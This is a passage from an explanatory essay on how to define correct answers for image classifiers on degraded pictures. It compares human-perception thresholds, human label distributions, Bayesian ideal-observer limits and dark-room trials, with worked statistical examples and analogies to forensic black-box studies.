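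Their measure of visible change, Δv, is based on Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), an existing estimate of image quality that compares a changed picture with its original. A VIF of 1 means perfect quality. Δv is 1 − VIF, except that it is 0 when the change is invisible or improves the picture. The thresholds below are all values of Δv.

Hu and colleagues define two requirements. Correctness-preservation concerns accuracy:

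accuracy of f on changed pictures with Δv ≤ t_c ≥ accuracy of f on the original pictures

Here f is the vision system and t_c is the largest change that leaves human accuracy intact. Prediction-preservation makes a similar comparison for prediction consistency, the share of answers that stay the same after the change:

P( f(x′) = f(x) ) for Δv ≤ t_p ≥ P( f(x′) = f(x) ) for Δv ≤ ε

The threshold t_p is the largest change that leaves people's answers unchanged, and ε is a very small change. The comparison with ε is needed because even a barely noticeable change alters some answers, so requiring identical answers every time would be unrealistic.

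To estimate the thresholds, the researchers selected eight kinds of change using a checklist of hazards in computer vision. They made 1,000 pairs of original and changed pictures for each kind. Participants saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise, and decided whether the picture contained a car. Five people judged each picture, and nobody saw two versions of the same one. Participants gave 80,000 answers in total, half of them for original pictures.

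The researchers then grouped the pairs by Δv, computed human accuracy in each group, and smoothed the results into a curve. A binomial test, which estimates whether a difference in success rates could be due to chance, located the value of Δv at which accuracy dropped significantly below that for the originals. This value is t_c. They found t_p in the same way from the share of unchanged answers. Some of the results for car pictures from ImageNet were:

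| Kind of change | t_c (accuracy) | t_p (same answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

People tolerate a lot of blur, noise and compression when they only have to spot a car. For changes in image contrast, people's answers begin to shift at a threshold of 0.28, but their accuracy holds up to 0.77. Accuracy can stay the same while answers change, as long as about as many change from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

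The requirement demands strong evidence that accuracy does not drop, but it sets no minimum accuracy, because it compares a system only with itself. When Hu and colleagues tested ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise inside the human range, its accuracy fell by an estimated 0.45 percentage points. It failed because the test requires 95% confidence that there is no drop at all. In their illustration with three photographs of cars, however, ResNet-50 recognises only one of the three originals but passes because it also recognises a third of the brightened versions. An engineer would need a separate requirement for accuracy on clean pictures.

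This approach uses human judgements only to set the limit t_c, and even that limit depends on the original class, because human accuracy is the share of people who gave the original answer. The limit is also an average over pictures that can differ greatly in how recognisable they are at the same Δv. Some pictures inside the range may therefore be unrecognisable to everyone, yet the system still loses credit for missing the car in them. The system also loses no credit for failing on pictures outside the range that most people would recognise. Human label distributions avoid both problems, but they require people to label each picture.

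### Comparing models with people across the whole range

Hu and colleagues look for a single cutoff, but Shen and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, compare models with people at every degree of visible change. For each type of damage, they plot one curve of accuracy against Δv for people and another for a network, then compare the areas under the curves. They do the same for prediction consistency.

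They considered simply putting people in AlexNet's place in the Corruption Error. But a single ratio can hide a lead at some levels of damage behind a deficit at others. They therefore use two metrics. The Human-Relative Model Robustness Index (HMRI) is

HMRI = 1 − (area by which people lead the model) / (total area under the human curve)

It is 1 if the model is at least as good as people everywhere. The Model Robustness Superiority Index (MRSI) is

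MRSI = (area by which the model leads people) / (total area under the model's curve)

The MRSI is 0 if the model never does better than people. Suppose people get 90% right over the milder half of the range and 50% over the harsher half, while a model gets 95% and 30%. The area under the human curve is 0.7, and the area under the model's curve is 0.625. People lead by 20 points over the harsher half, an area of 0.1, so the HMRI is 1 − 0.1/0.7, or about 0.86. The model leads by 5 points over the milder half, an area of 0.025, so the MRSI is 0.025/0.625, or 0.04.

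The study covers 14 types of damage, including four kinds of noise, six kinds of blur, frost, and changes in brightness and colour. It does not cover cropping or geometric distortion, because VIF works only when pixels stay in place. The 19 networks range from AlexNet to CLIP and DINOv2. Shen and colleagues found that none of them matched people over the whole range in both accuracy and consistency. A few did slightly better than people at particular levels of damage.

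The gap was also larger than earlier tests had indicated. When the researchers divided the scale of visible change into 40 equal parts, many parts contained fewer than 20 pictures from ImageNet-C. A network can do well at the benchmark's preset strengths and badly between or beyond them. Fine-tuning networks on pictures from the whole range made them more robust relative to people.

People were about equally robust to some related types of damage, such as different kinds of noise, so researchers could test people on one kind and reuse the result for the others. The networks' robustness varied across these types, which is a reason not to infer a network's weaknesses from people's. This difference between people and networks is a finding about the networks available at the time.

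Shen and colleagues judge answers by the original class, so they score a model that recognises more than people do very differently from VisAlign. Suppose 10% of viewers label a dark photograph of an elephant "elephant" and 90% choose "cannot tell", while a model gives "elephant" 95% and "cannot tell" 5%. Shen and colleagues would count the model's answer as correct, and enough such answers at the same level of damage would raise its MRSI. In VisAlign, the model's distance from the human label is 0.69, slightly worse than the 0.673 a model would get for giving only 30% to an answer on which everyone agrees. Lee and colleagues accept that a model might have superhuman perception, but they want to establish it separately, in controlled trials.

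I think each of these scores is reasonable for its own purpose. A score meant to measure how much a model can extract from damaged pictures shouldn't penalise it for extracting more than people can. But if people need to be able to check the model's answers by looking, a confident "elephant" on a picture that nine in ten viewers find unrecognisable is a problem even when it is right, because those viewers can't tell it from a confident mistake.

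### Which humans, and under what conditions?

The main objection to any human standard is that what humans can perceive depends on who looks, for how long, on which screen, and which answers they can choose from. The studies address part of this objection.

Lee and colleagues restrict the standard to people who know the ten mammals and have working vision, and they chose the animals so that nearly everyone qualifies. The high agreement between workers supports this choice. The approach does not carry over to specialist images, because ordinary viewers lack the expertise and surveying a hundred radiologists per picture is hardly practical. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and call for cheaper methods. Shen and colleagues reply that earlier comparisons used fewer participants, and that thousands of them give a better estimate of the average person, with less influence from outliers. That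 is a good answer if the average person is the right benchmark, but a requirement for a car might better refer to attentive drivers.

Hu and colleagues checked whether their thresholds depend on the pictures they used. They drew two random subsets, each with 60% of the images, and fitted the curves again. The new curves agreed with the full ones for all eight kinds of change, so the thresholds are stable for new pictures from the same source. The researchers stress that the thresholds do not transfer to a different source. For frost, t_c is 0.84 on ImageNet and 0.61 on the much smaller pictures of CIFAR-10. The check also kept the same participants, viewing time and two answer options, so it does not test whether the thresholds depend on those.

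The studies differ most in viewing time. Hu and colleagues and Shen and colleagues showed each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask. The short exposure limits recurrent processing, in which the brain feeds its first impression back and refines it, and the researchers think this makes the comparison with a network fairer. Workers in the VisAlign survey received no instruction about time. The limit makes sense for a scientific comparison, but it probably makes a safety requirement too lenient, since people will recognise some pictures in two seconds that they would miss in a fifth of a second, and the system is not required to recognise those. Hu and colleagues reduce the problem by also measuring people on the original pictures under the same time limit, so that t_c reflects the loss caused by the damage rather than by the short viewing time. But a longer look presumably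 helps more with a foggy picture than with a clear one, and this baseline does not correct for that difference.

The objection about screens has no comparable reply. All three groups recruited through Mechanical Turk, so their participants used whatever displays they had, in whatever light. A large sample doesn't remove the effect of bad screens, because the average still includes them. This is unlikely to matter much for blur or compression, but it could decide the result for darkness, because a bright monitor in a dim room may show an outline that a phone in sunlight does not.

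The answer options can change the label even when perception stays the same. Suppose a photograph of an elephant is so dark that a viewer sees nothing in it. In the VisAlign survey, the viewer chooses "cannot tell", which becomes the correct answer if others do the same. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, the viewer must guess one of 16 classes and has about a 6% chance of matching the original class. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the viewer chooses between "car" and "not car", and would be correct to answer "not car" because they see no car.

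## How much the degraded image itself can tell

Human answers to the same file can change with the screen, the viewing time and the answer options. The third standard does not depend on a human viewer. It defines the correct answer as the probability of each class, given the degraded image x′ and prior knowledge about the classes. An ideal observer would report these probabilities.

The probabilities follow from Bayes' rule:

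P(y | x′) = P(x′ | y) × P(y) / P(x′)

P(y) is the base rate of class y. P(x′ | y), the likelihood, is how often pictures of that class turn into exactly this degraded image. P(x′) is how often that image occurs across all classes, and dividing by it makes the class probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the only classes are elephant and bear, and a certain dark blotch is three times as common in darkened images of elephants as in darkened images of bears. The blotch has a 75% chance of being an elephant if the collection has equal numbers of each animal, but a chance of 3/(3 + 99), or about 3%, if it has 99 bears for every elephant.

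### What processing can add

People often brighten a dark picture, or remove noise from it, before trying to recognise what it shows. This can make an object easier to see, but it can't add information about the class. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, state the principle for a class y, an image x and a processed version z of that image:

I(x, y) ≥ I(z, y)

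I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Turgeman and Tirer also prove that, for two classes, the best possible classifier never makes fewer errors on z than on x. This is because anyone who has the unprocessed image can process it themselves, and so can do everything that someone with only the processed image can do.

The principle applies only if the processing depends on the image and not on the label. An experimenter who knows that a photograph shows an elephant and retouches the trunk adds information. If a program that has learned from many photographs what animals look like turns a grey smear into a sharp elephant, the added detail comes from general knowledge about animals. An ideal observer already has that knowledge, so the sharp picture is no better evidence of an elephant than the smear was.

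In practice, though, processing often helps. Turgeman and Tirer trained a ResNet18 network on noisy pictures from CIFAR-10, with and without a denoising program that had learned from 15,000 other, clean pictures. Denoising reduced the network's error rate, and the benefit first grew and then shrank as they added training pictures. They found the same pattern in a mathematical model with two classes, where the best possible error rate is known. With 10,000 training examples, suitably reducing the data from 2,000 dimensions to 1,000 cut the classifier's errors by about 5% or 6%.

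Such gains don't contradict the inequality, because a classifier trained on a limited number of examples uses only part of the information in an image. If it does better after processing, it was failing to use information that the unprocessed image already contained.

### Two animals in noise

For very simple images, the ideal observer's accuracy is easy to calculate. Suppose an experimenter has one clean picture of an elephant and one of a tiger, tosses a coin to choose between them, and adds independent Gaussian noise to every pixel. The observer knows both clean pictures and has to say which one the experimenter chose. How hard this is depends on the sensitivity index d′ (pronounced "d prime"), the distance between the clean pictures divided by the standard deviation σ of the noise:

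d′ = √( Σ (eᵢ − tᵢ)² ) / σ

Here eᵢ and tᵢ are the values of pixel i in the elephant and tiger pictures. The ideal observer names whichever clean picture is closer to the noisy one. It makes a mistake only when the noise pushes the image more than halfway towards the other picture, so

accuracy = Φ(d′/2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. Turgeman and Tirer's formula for the lowest possible error gives the same result.

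Suppose the two pictures differ at 900 pixels, each time by a tenth of σ. Using one pixel, the ideal observer has a d′ of 0.1 and is right 52% of the time. Using all 900 raises d′ to √900 × 0.1 = 3 and accuracy to 93%. The observer only has to compare a weighted sum of the pixel values with a threshold, which is the method *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* describes for detecting a known pattern in Gaussian noise.

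People use less of the available information. Their efficiency is the squared ratio of the two d′ values:

efficiency = (d′ of the person / d′ of the ideal observer)²

A person with 10% efficiency has a d′ of 3 × √0.1, or 0.95, and is right 68% of the time. An ideal observer restricted to 90 of the 900 pixels would do equally well, because √90 × 0.1 is also 0.95. Efficiency is the square of the ratio between the person's d′ and that of an ideal observer using all 900 pixels, so one can read it as the share of the evidence that the person uses.

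| Standard deviation of the noise | d′, ideal observer | Accuracy, ideal observer | d′, person with 10% efficiency | Accuracy, person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 3 | 93% | 0.95 | 68% |
| 10σ | 0.3 | 56% | 0.095 | 52% |

With ten times the noise, both the person and the ideal observer are close to guessing. But poor human performance does not always mean that little information is left. If a person with 10% efficiency gets 60% right, an ideal observer would get 79%. If a person with only 3% efficiency gets 60% right, an ideal observer would get 93%.

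The third standard also determines how confident an answer should be. For an elephant picture with a typical amount of misleading noise, the ideal observer gives "elephant" a probability of 99% at the first noise level and 51% at the second. A model that reports 99% at the second level is badly overconfident, even if the picture came from the elephant.

### Measured human efficiency

Experimenters usually compare thresholds instead of d′ values. They find the faintest signal with which a person reaches a chosen accuracy, then do the same for a program that implements the ideal observer. Pelli and Farell (1999), in *Why use noise?*, define efficiency as the ideal observer's threshold energy divided by the person's. Energy is the squared contrast summed over the image. A person with 10% efficiency needs ten times the ideal observer's energy, or about 3.2 times its contrast.

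In *Human Efficiency for Recognizing 3-D Objects in Luminance Noise*, Tjan, Braje and colleagues (1995) measured this for a wedge, a cone, a cylinder and a pyramid. They rendered each object from eight viewpoints, as a shaded object, a line drawing, and a large and a small silhouette. In each trial, one of the 32 views appeared in Gaussian noise for a second, and the observer pressed one of four buttons to identify the object. The threshold was the contrast at which 79% of answers were correct. The ideal observer compared the noisy image with all 32 clean views, added up the likelihoods of each object's eight views, and chose the object with the largest sum.

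| Task | Average efficiency |
|---|---|
| Recognising line drawings | 2.7% |
| Recognising shaded objects | 3.3% |
| Recognising large silhouettes | 4.5% |
| Recognising small silhouettes | 7.8% |
| Detecting whether any object is present | 1.5% to 4.7% |
| Identifying letters | 11.8% to 16.3% |

The only two participants had co-written the paper and knew the objects very well. Practice seems to help slightly, so untrained viewers would probably have done a little worse. Tjan and colleagues concluded that human processing limited recognition more than the information in the images did. For example, the ideal observer needed the least energy for line drawings, yet people were least efficient with them.

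Random noise inside the visual system could not explain the low human efficiency, because the noise on the screen was strong enough to swamp it. In a companion study, *Human efficiency for recognizing and detecting low-pass filtered objects*, Braje, Tjan and Legge (1995) blurred the objects to test whether people were failing to use fine detail. If they were, removing the detail should have hurt only the ideal observer and raised human efficiency, but it did not.

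The gap arose partly because the ideal observer had exact information about where each object would appear on the screen. When small silhouettes could appear in any of 1,000 positions, the ideal observer needed twice as much energy, while people needed no more than before. Human efficiency therefore doubled, although people had not become any better at the task.

Efficiency also varies a lot between tasks. *Seeing and Hearing a Word* (Dubois, Poeppel and Pelli, 2013) gives about 20% for detecting a small striped pattern and 1% for identifying a word, and attributes the difference to people's inefficiency at combining the many parts of a word. *Object classification for human and ideal observers* (Liu, Knill and Kersten) reports efficiencies of up to 20% when people had studied a bent wire object from 11 angles and then chose which of two noisy views matched it better. So 10% is not a fixed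 rate for converting human accuracy on elephants into the ideal observer's.

The studies of human perception described earlier used very different viewing times. Pelli and Farell report that efficiency for letters stayed the same for exposures from 60 milliseconds to 4 seconds. Viewing time may matter more for photographs, since they contain more to examine.

### An image that only looks black

Suppose a program darkens a grey-scale photograph of an elephant by dividing every pixel value by 64 and rounding down, so that the values run from 0 to 3 instead of 0 to 255. On an ordinary screen the picture looks black, and viewers report seeing nothing. Multiplying every value by 85 turns the levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 into 0, 85, 170 and 255, and the elephant reappears in four shades.

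The dark file already contained the elephant before its pixel values were multiplied by 85. Dividing the brightened file by 85 recovers the dark one, so the two contain exactly the same information, and an ideal observer gives both the same probabilities. A second black picture looks the same on the screen as the dark file, but its pixels are all zero. Multiplying them by 85 still gives zeros, so the ideal observer has only the base rates to go on.

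Pelli and Farell's account of thresholds helps explain why people and programs differ so much here. A person's threshold energy is proportional to N + N_eq, where N is the noise in the picture and N_eq is the equivalent noise, which the person's visual system adds. The ideal observer's threshold is proportional to N alone. If the darkened picture contains no noise, the ideal observer can use even the smallest difference between pixels, while a person still needs one large enough to stand out from N_eq. Pelli and Farell give an overall efficiency of 0.2% for detecting fine gratings without added noise and almost 10% for letters in strong noise. They attribute most of the inefficiency with gratings to equivalent noise.

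Under the human standard, the correct answer for the first picture is "cannot tell" for the dark file and "elephant" for the brightened one, although a single multiplication turns one into the other. This is odd, but reasonable if the purpose is to say what a person could check on that screen. However, an image can contain information that people cannot see, so a model that answers "elephant" for the dark file may be using information in the pixels.

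Under the original-class standard, the correct answer for the second picture is still "elephant", even though the file is only a grid of zeros. So knowing the label doesn't mean it can be recovered from the image either.

The same darkening program can produce either kind of picture. If every value in the original photograph lies between 64 and 127, all of them become 1 and the elephant disappears. Photographs taken in the dark also contain noise from the camera's sensor, and values from 0 to 3 may contain little else. Brightening multiplies the noise and the differences between objects by the same factor, so d′ stays the same.

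A network trained on ordinary photographs may fail on a dark image file but succeed on a brightened copy. Turgeman and Tirer call it trivial that a trained classifier does better when processing makes its input more like its training pictures. The failure on the dark file then comes from the network's training and is not evidence that the file lacks information about the class.

### Can anyone compute it for real photographs?

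The main objection to this standard is that nobody can compute the correct answer for natural photographs. Tjan and colleagues could store every clean picture that might occur, because there were only 32. But elephants appear in countless poses, places and kinds of light, and P(x′ | elephant) depends on how common each is. Rashidi, Ehinger and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal visual search based on a model of target detectability*, note that such observers are optimal only if they are given the true distributions, and that the usual ways of estimating them for simple targets do not transfer easily to natural scenes. Pelli and Farell name diagnostic radiology as another task for which ideal performance is hard to calculate.

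Using the benchmark's own clean photographs as the stored pictures would reveal very little about whether a noisy image lets anyone recognise an unfamiliar elephant, because the observer would only have to recognise a particular photograph. If two photographs of 224 by 224 pixels typically differ by 50 grey levels at each pixel, the distance between them is 224 × 50, or 11,200. Even with a noise standard deviation of 200, the strongest that Dodge and Karam used, d′ is 56 (ignoring the limits of the pixel scale), so an observer that had stored both photographs would practically never confuse them.

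Researchers have made more progress with narrower tasks. *Optimal speed estimation in natural image movies predicts human performance* constructs an ideal observer that estimates speed from such movies, and finds that human performance parallels the observer's. But the observer receives the movies through a model of the eye, so it makes optimal use of only the information the eye passes on, not everything in the file. Speed is also a single quantity, unlike membership of the class "elephant".

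The base rates can also be uncertain. A benchmark's designers choose them, but the owner of a wildlife camera can only estimate how many elephants pass it. For two classes, one can report the likelihood ratio, such as three to one for the dark blotch, and let users apply their own base rates. This separates the evidence in the image from people's prior assumptions.

The ideal observer also uses every clue, including those unrelated to the animal. If elephants in a collection usually stand on dry grass, a patch of dry grass raises the probability of "elephant" even when fog hides the animal completely. If all the elephant photographs came from one camera with an unusual resolution, the dimensions of an entirely black file could reveal the class. A designer who wants to know whether the animal is still visible has to remove such clues first.

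Estimating the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a given collection, gives a partial answer. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) estimates it for two classes without training a classifier. If an image has true probability c of belonging to one class, the best possible classifier is wrong about it with probability c or 1 − c, whichever is smaller. The average of these values over the images estimates the Bayes error. For four images with probabilities of 90%, 80%, 60% and 50%, the values are 10%, 20%, 40% and 50%, and the estimate is 30%.

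The method needs probabilities that, as *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) remarks, "only an oracle would know." The paper also shows a case in which the older method's estimate of the lowest possible error was higher than the test error of a Vision Transformer. Shares of human answers could replace the missing probabilities, but for the elephant with pixel values from 0 to 3 they would show only that people saw nothing. Well-calibrated probabilities can also mislead. If a forecaster always reported the base rates of two equally common classes, the method would give a Bayes error of 50%, however clear the images were.

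Another partial answer is to train a network on the degradation and test it on new images. If the network names the right class for 70% of them, the ideal observer must also reach about 70% or more on that kind of image, because it does at least as well as any real classifier. Some networks trained on a distortion have beaten people at classifying the distorted images, which can show that the human viewers missed information in them. The result is an average, so it doesn't reveal which individual images were recognisable. Proper scoring rules can still be used to grade a model's probabilities on such images without knowing the ideal observer's. On average, these rules reward a forecaster for reporting the probabilities it actually holds.

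A network that fails shows much less, because a different design or more training data might succeed. Showing that no classifier could do better requires an argument from how the images were made, as with the grid of zeros. There is usually no such argument for a heavily fogged photograph, so the ideal observer's accuracy could be anywhere between the best network's so far and 100%.

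## Deciding from one image and running a controlled trial

Nobody can compute the ideal observer's probabilities for most photographs, but anyone who knows what was in front of the camera can check a classifier's guess. Lee and colleagues discuss such a check in an appendix to the VisAlign paper, where they defend their use of human labels. The exchange between them and an imagined opponent has four steps:

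1. Once corruption has removed the essential features of the object, a model that still names a class is predicting from noise, so its answer is meaningless.
2. The opponent replies that an experiment can show whether the answer was right. Put an elephant in a dark room, let the machine guess, then turn up the lights.
3. Lee and colleagues answer that this is possible in a room but not with a static image. The possibility of such a trial therefore does not oblige a model to name the original class from a single image.
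4. They propose testing a model's safety first, by comparing it with people on degraded images, and its superhuman ability later, in controlled experiments with a separate dataset.

They accept that the machine might show superhuman perception in the dark room. In their example, only one person in 100 can confidently tell that the room contains an elephant, while the machine assigns 95% confidence to the class "elephant".

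### Is the model predicting from noise?

The claim that the model is predicting from noise is sound for a picture whose pixels are all zero. It is less secure for a picture that people cannot recognise, because a file can look black and still contain an outline that a program can use. For such a picture, the claim is a hypothesis, and the dark room is a good way to test it.

If the pixels contain no information about the animal, no machine can do better in the long run than one that ignores them. With ten equally likely animals, that means one right answer in ten. If a machine is right in six rooms out of ten, over hundreds of rooms, and the experimenter has removed every other clue, the dark images must contain information about the animal. So the opponent's experiment can refute the charge that the model is predicting from noise, even if it does not settle what a model should answer.

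### Turning up the lights on a photograph

The claim that a controlled experiment is infeasible with static images is hard to accept for VisAlign, because Lee and colleagues made all 200 of its degraded images from labelled photographs and so have a clean version of each. Looking at the clean photograph after the model has answered serves the same purpose as turning up the lights. ImageNet-C is a trial of this kind with 3.75 million images.

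In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) showed 2,000 labelled photographs on a large screen in a room without outside light. They photographed the screen with the ceiling lamps on and off and with many combinations of camera settings, which gave 202,000 pictures of known content. Some of the pictures had lost essential visual features. However, a screen gives off its own light, which makes it easier to see in the dark than an ordinary object. In a follow-up, *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) used objects that give off no light and took 192,000 pictures under six lighting settings.

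Natural photographs are harder because they have no clean original. *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (2020) offers a partial solution for street scenes. The annotators of its Dark Zurich dataset first looked at a night photograph alone and marked the regions they could classify with certainty. They then used a daytime photograph taken from roughly the same position to label some of the regions they had been unable to read. In those regions, both "invalid" and the true class count as correct. In readable regions, "invalid" counts as an error, just as a wrong class does. This method works for buildings and roads, which stay in place, but a daytime photograph can't identify an animal that crossed the street at night.

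If the camera is still pointing at the scene, it can take another picture with a longer exposure, which adds information that brightening the old file would not. Im, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement Plasticity*, report that the network CLIP classified 49% of the screen pictures correctly with automatic exposure, and 82% when the researchers chose, from 27 combinations of camera settings, the one that gave a related model the highest confidence. For the objects that give off no light, the figures were 38% and 61%.

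Lee and colleagues are right that no trial is possible when a single dark photograph is the only record of a scene and nobody can revisit it. Many photographs that a deployed system must classify are of this kind.

### What the evaluator knows and what the model knows

A model need not always name the original class, whether or not a trial is feasible. Suppose someone hides a coin under a cup. Lifting the cup will show whether the coin is heads, but a guesser has no reason to claim "heads" beforehand. Likewise, an evaluator with the clean photograph can mark "elephant" right or wrong, but the model can base its answer only on the dark photograph and what it has learned about animals and cameras.

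Forensic black-box studies also separate what the researchers know from what the participants know. *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* describes how examiners compare pairs of samples, such as a fingerprint from a crime scene and one from a known person, when only the researchers know whether both have the same source. The first large study of fingerprint examiners, by the FBI, found a false positive rate of 0.1% and a false negative rate of 7.5%, according to *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* (2019). Researchers use their knowledge of the source to measure how often examiners are right, but that knowledge doesn't mean an examiner should declare a match on an unreadable print.

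VisAlign's reliability score mixes the two kinds of knowledge. On a picture that most people cannot recognise, a model earns 1 point for abstaining and 0 for naming the original class, and it loses c points for naming a wrong animal, where c is a penalty the user sets. Lee and colleagues explain that naming the original class does no harm "since it is a correct answer". But by their own argument, an answer drawn from noise is meaningless even when it happens to match the original class. The model cannot distinguish the guesses that will match from those that won't, so the same behaviour can score 0 or lose c points.

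The exemption also doesn't reward a model for seeing better than people. With c = 450, one of the values they use, a model that names the animal correctly in 95% of such pictures averages 0.95 × 0 − 0.05 × 450 = −22.5 per picture, while abstaining would score +1. Even a model that was never wrong would score only 0 by naming the animal, so it would also do better to abstain.

### Designing the dark-room trial

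Correctly classifying one photo of an elephant in a dark room proves very little. A classifier that answers "elephant" with 95% confidence for every dark image would always pass that test, even if the photo were completely black.

A proper trial needs many rooms. For each occupied room, the experimenter picks one of ten kinds of animal at random, with equal probability and independently of earlier picks. A machine that gets no information from the image then has a 10% chance of being right, whatever its strategy. Animals of the same kind should be different individuals in different poses, because 20 photographs of the same elephant would test little more than one photograph would.

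Some rooms should be empty, to test whether the machine names an animal when there is none. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) similarly lists open-set design, in which some samples have no match, among the desirable features of a forensic trial, along with blind testing and independent researchers. In the dark-room trial, blinding would mean that the people operating the machine don't know what is in the rooms either. File names and furnishings must not reveal it.

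The machine and the human participants should receive the same image files, because a person standing in the room could hear or smell the elephant. People should also be free to brighten the picture on a good screen. Otherwise, the trial might only show that a program can read pixel values that a monitor does not display.

Whether to offer "cannot tell" is a difficult choice. Suppose a machine looks at 100 occupied rooms, declines to answer for 80, and is right about 18 of the other 20. Its accuracy is 90% if the researchers leave out the abstentions, 98% if they count them as correct and 18% if they count them as wrong. Forensic scientists have had this dispute for years over the answer "inconclusive":

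- *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* notes that researchers almost always treat such answers as correct.
- The FBI's error rates leave them out.
- *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* describes calculations that count all of them as correct and others that count all of them as incorrect.
- Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, defend counting them neither as errors nor as correct answers in their study of handwriting examiners.

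*How to make better forensic decisions* explains the problem with letting examiners answer "inconclusive". They have to set two thresholds, one for declaring a match and one for excluding it, and every case in between drops out of the data. Two examiners who see equally well can therefore produce different results because one is more cautious. The same applies to people in VisAlign's survey, who had to choose "cannot tell" unless they were certain.

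The trial can avoid the problem by collecting more information from each participant. The people and the machine first name the most likely of the ten animals, even if they are guessing. They then give the probability that their answer is right and the probability that the room is empty, and say whether they would rather have abstained. Researchers can score these responses afterwards under any of the three standards.

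### How many right answers are enough?

For 20 occupied rooms, the probability that pure guessing gives at least six right answers is

P(X ≥ 6) = Σ C(20, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.011

The sum runs from k = 6 to k = 20, and C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k rooms the machine gets right. The table gives this probability for several pass marks, and the chance that a machine with a true accuracy of 30% would pass.

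| Pass mark (out of 20) | Chance of passing by guessing | Chance of passing with 30% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.3% | 89% |
| 5 | 4.3% | 76% |
| 6 | 1.1% | 58% |
| 7 | 0.2% | 39% |

Six is a reasonable pass mark if the experimenter wants to be fairly sure that a success is not luck. However, a machine with a real but weak ability to classify the images would fail about four times in ten. A machine that is right half the time would pass 98% of the time.

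The 1.1% applies to one model and one pass mark fixed in advance. If a laboratory tests 60 models that see nothing, there is about a 49% chance that at least one gets six or more right, assuming their guesses are independent. Reporting only that model's result would be misleading.

Six right answers would show that the machine gets information from the dark images, but not that its perception is superhuman. Suppose a person is right about two of the same 20 rooms, both of which the machine got wrong. If the two were equally good, each of the eight rooms that only one of them got right would be equally likely to go to either. The machine would then win at least six of the eight with a probability of 37/256, or 14%, so this result is only weak evidence that the machine is better. With the same proportions in 100 rooms, the machine would have 30 wins and the person 10, and the probability of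 the machine winning at least that many would be only 0.1%. A claim about people in general would also need many participants.

### What 95% confidence shows

Lee and colleagues contrast the machine's 95% confidence with the one person in 100 who confidently recognises the elephant. These figures measure different things, since the first is a single machine's probability for its own answer and the second is a share of people. Many of the other 99 people might have chosen "elephant" if they had been made to guess, and the machine may report 95% for anything dark. The small model that Ferdous tested gave nearly the same confidence whether or not it could identify the food in the photograph.

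Testing whether 95% confidence is calibrated takes many answers given at that confidence, because chance can strongly affect the results of a small sample. A machine that is right 86% of the time would get 20 out of 20 right about one time in 20. Ruling out an accuracy of 95% or lower by the same one-in-20 threshold would take 59 right answers in a row.

The empty rooms provide a separate check. If the machine also reports 95% for "elephant" when the room is empty, the user can't treat its high confidence in the occupied rooms as evidence that an animal is there.

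### From many trials to one later answer

Suppose the machine passes the trial and later receives a dark photograph in which people see nothing. It answers "elephant" with 95% confidence. The trial justifies trusting this answer if the photograph is comparable to one drawn at random from the trial's images. This requires the same conditions, the same base rates and calibrated confidence.

A classifier's confidence needs to be calibrated for the conditions in which the image was taken, including the camera, the amount of light and the kind of scene. Calibration over a broad collection isn't enough. Suppose a classifier gives every answer 80% confidence, and is right about 95% of the bright pictures and 20% of the dark ones. If four fifths of the collection is bright, its overall accuracy is exactly 80%, so it looks perfectly calibrated even though its confidence should be only 20% for a dark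 picture.

How people use the machine is also part of the conditions. *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* similarly argues that judging the reliability of an examiner's particular decision also requires checking that the examiner followed the method. For a classifier, taking 27 exposures of a scene and keeping the most confident answer is a different method from classifying one exposure. Suppose an uninformative exposure has a 2% chance of producing a wrong answer with very high confidence. If 27 such exposures were independent, the chance of at least one such answer would be 42%, although exposures of the same scene are rarely independent. Im and colleagues warn that choosing a single exposure by confidence alone tends to produce overconfident mistakes. They instead select several exposures that resemble ordinary photographs, as measured inside the network, and combine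 the resulting predictions by vote.

Base rates can matter even more. Suppose the machine answers "elephant" for 95% of elephants and 1% of other animals. In the trial, where one animal in ten is an elephant, an "elephant" answer is right 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.009) = 91% of the time. On a reserve where one animal in 1,000 is an elephant, it is right 0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.00999) = 9% of the time. The machine's confidence in that answer would have to fall from 91% to 9% to remain calibrated, even though it distinguishes elephants from other animals equally well in both places.

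If all three conditions hold, an answer with 95% confidence deserves about 95% trust, even when no person can see the elephant. Lee and colleagues are right that the mere possibility of a trial gives nobody a reason to trust a guess. But the opponent has a better argument than the one in the appendix, because a trial that researchers have run and the machine has passed does give a reason, even for single images. Such a trial supports only the report with its stated confidence, "elephant, 95%". A machine that passed can still have only 15% confidence on the next image, where abstaining may be the better choice.

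### Safety first, superhuman ability later

Lee and colleagues compare their two stages to drug development, where early trials test toxicity and side effects before later ones test whether the drug works. The comparison holds in some respects. A model that might recognise objects well in the dark should not be used until someone has checked how often it makes dangerous mistakes. Both kinds of trial also support conclusions only about cases like those tested. A drug that helped adults may not help infants, and a model that recognised zoo animals in a dark room may fail outdoors in fog.

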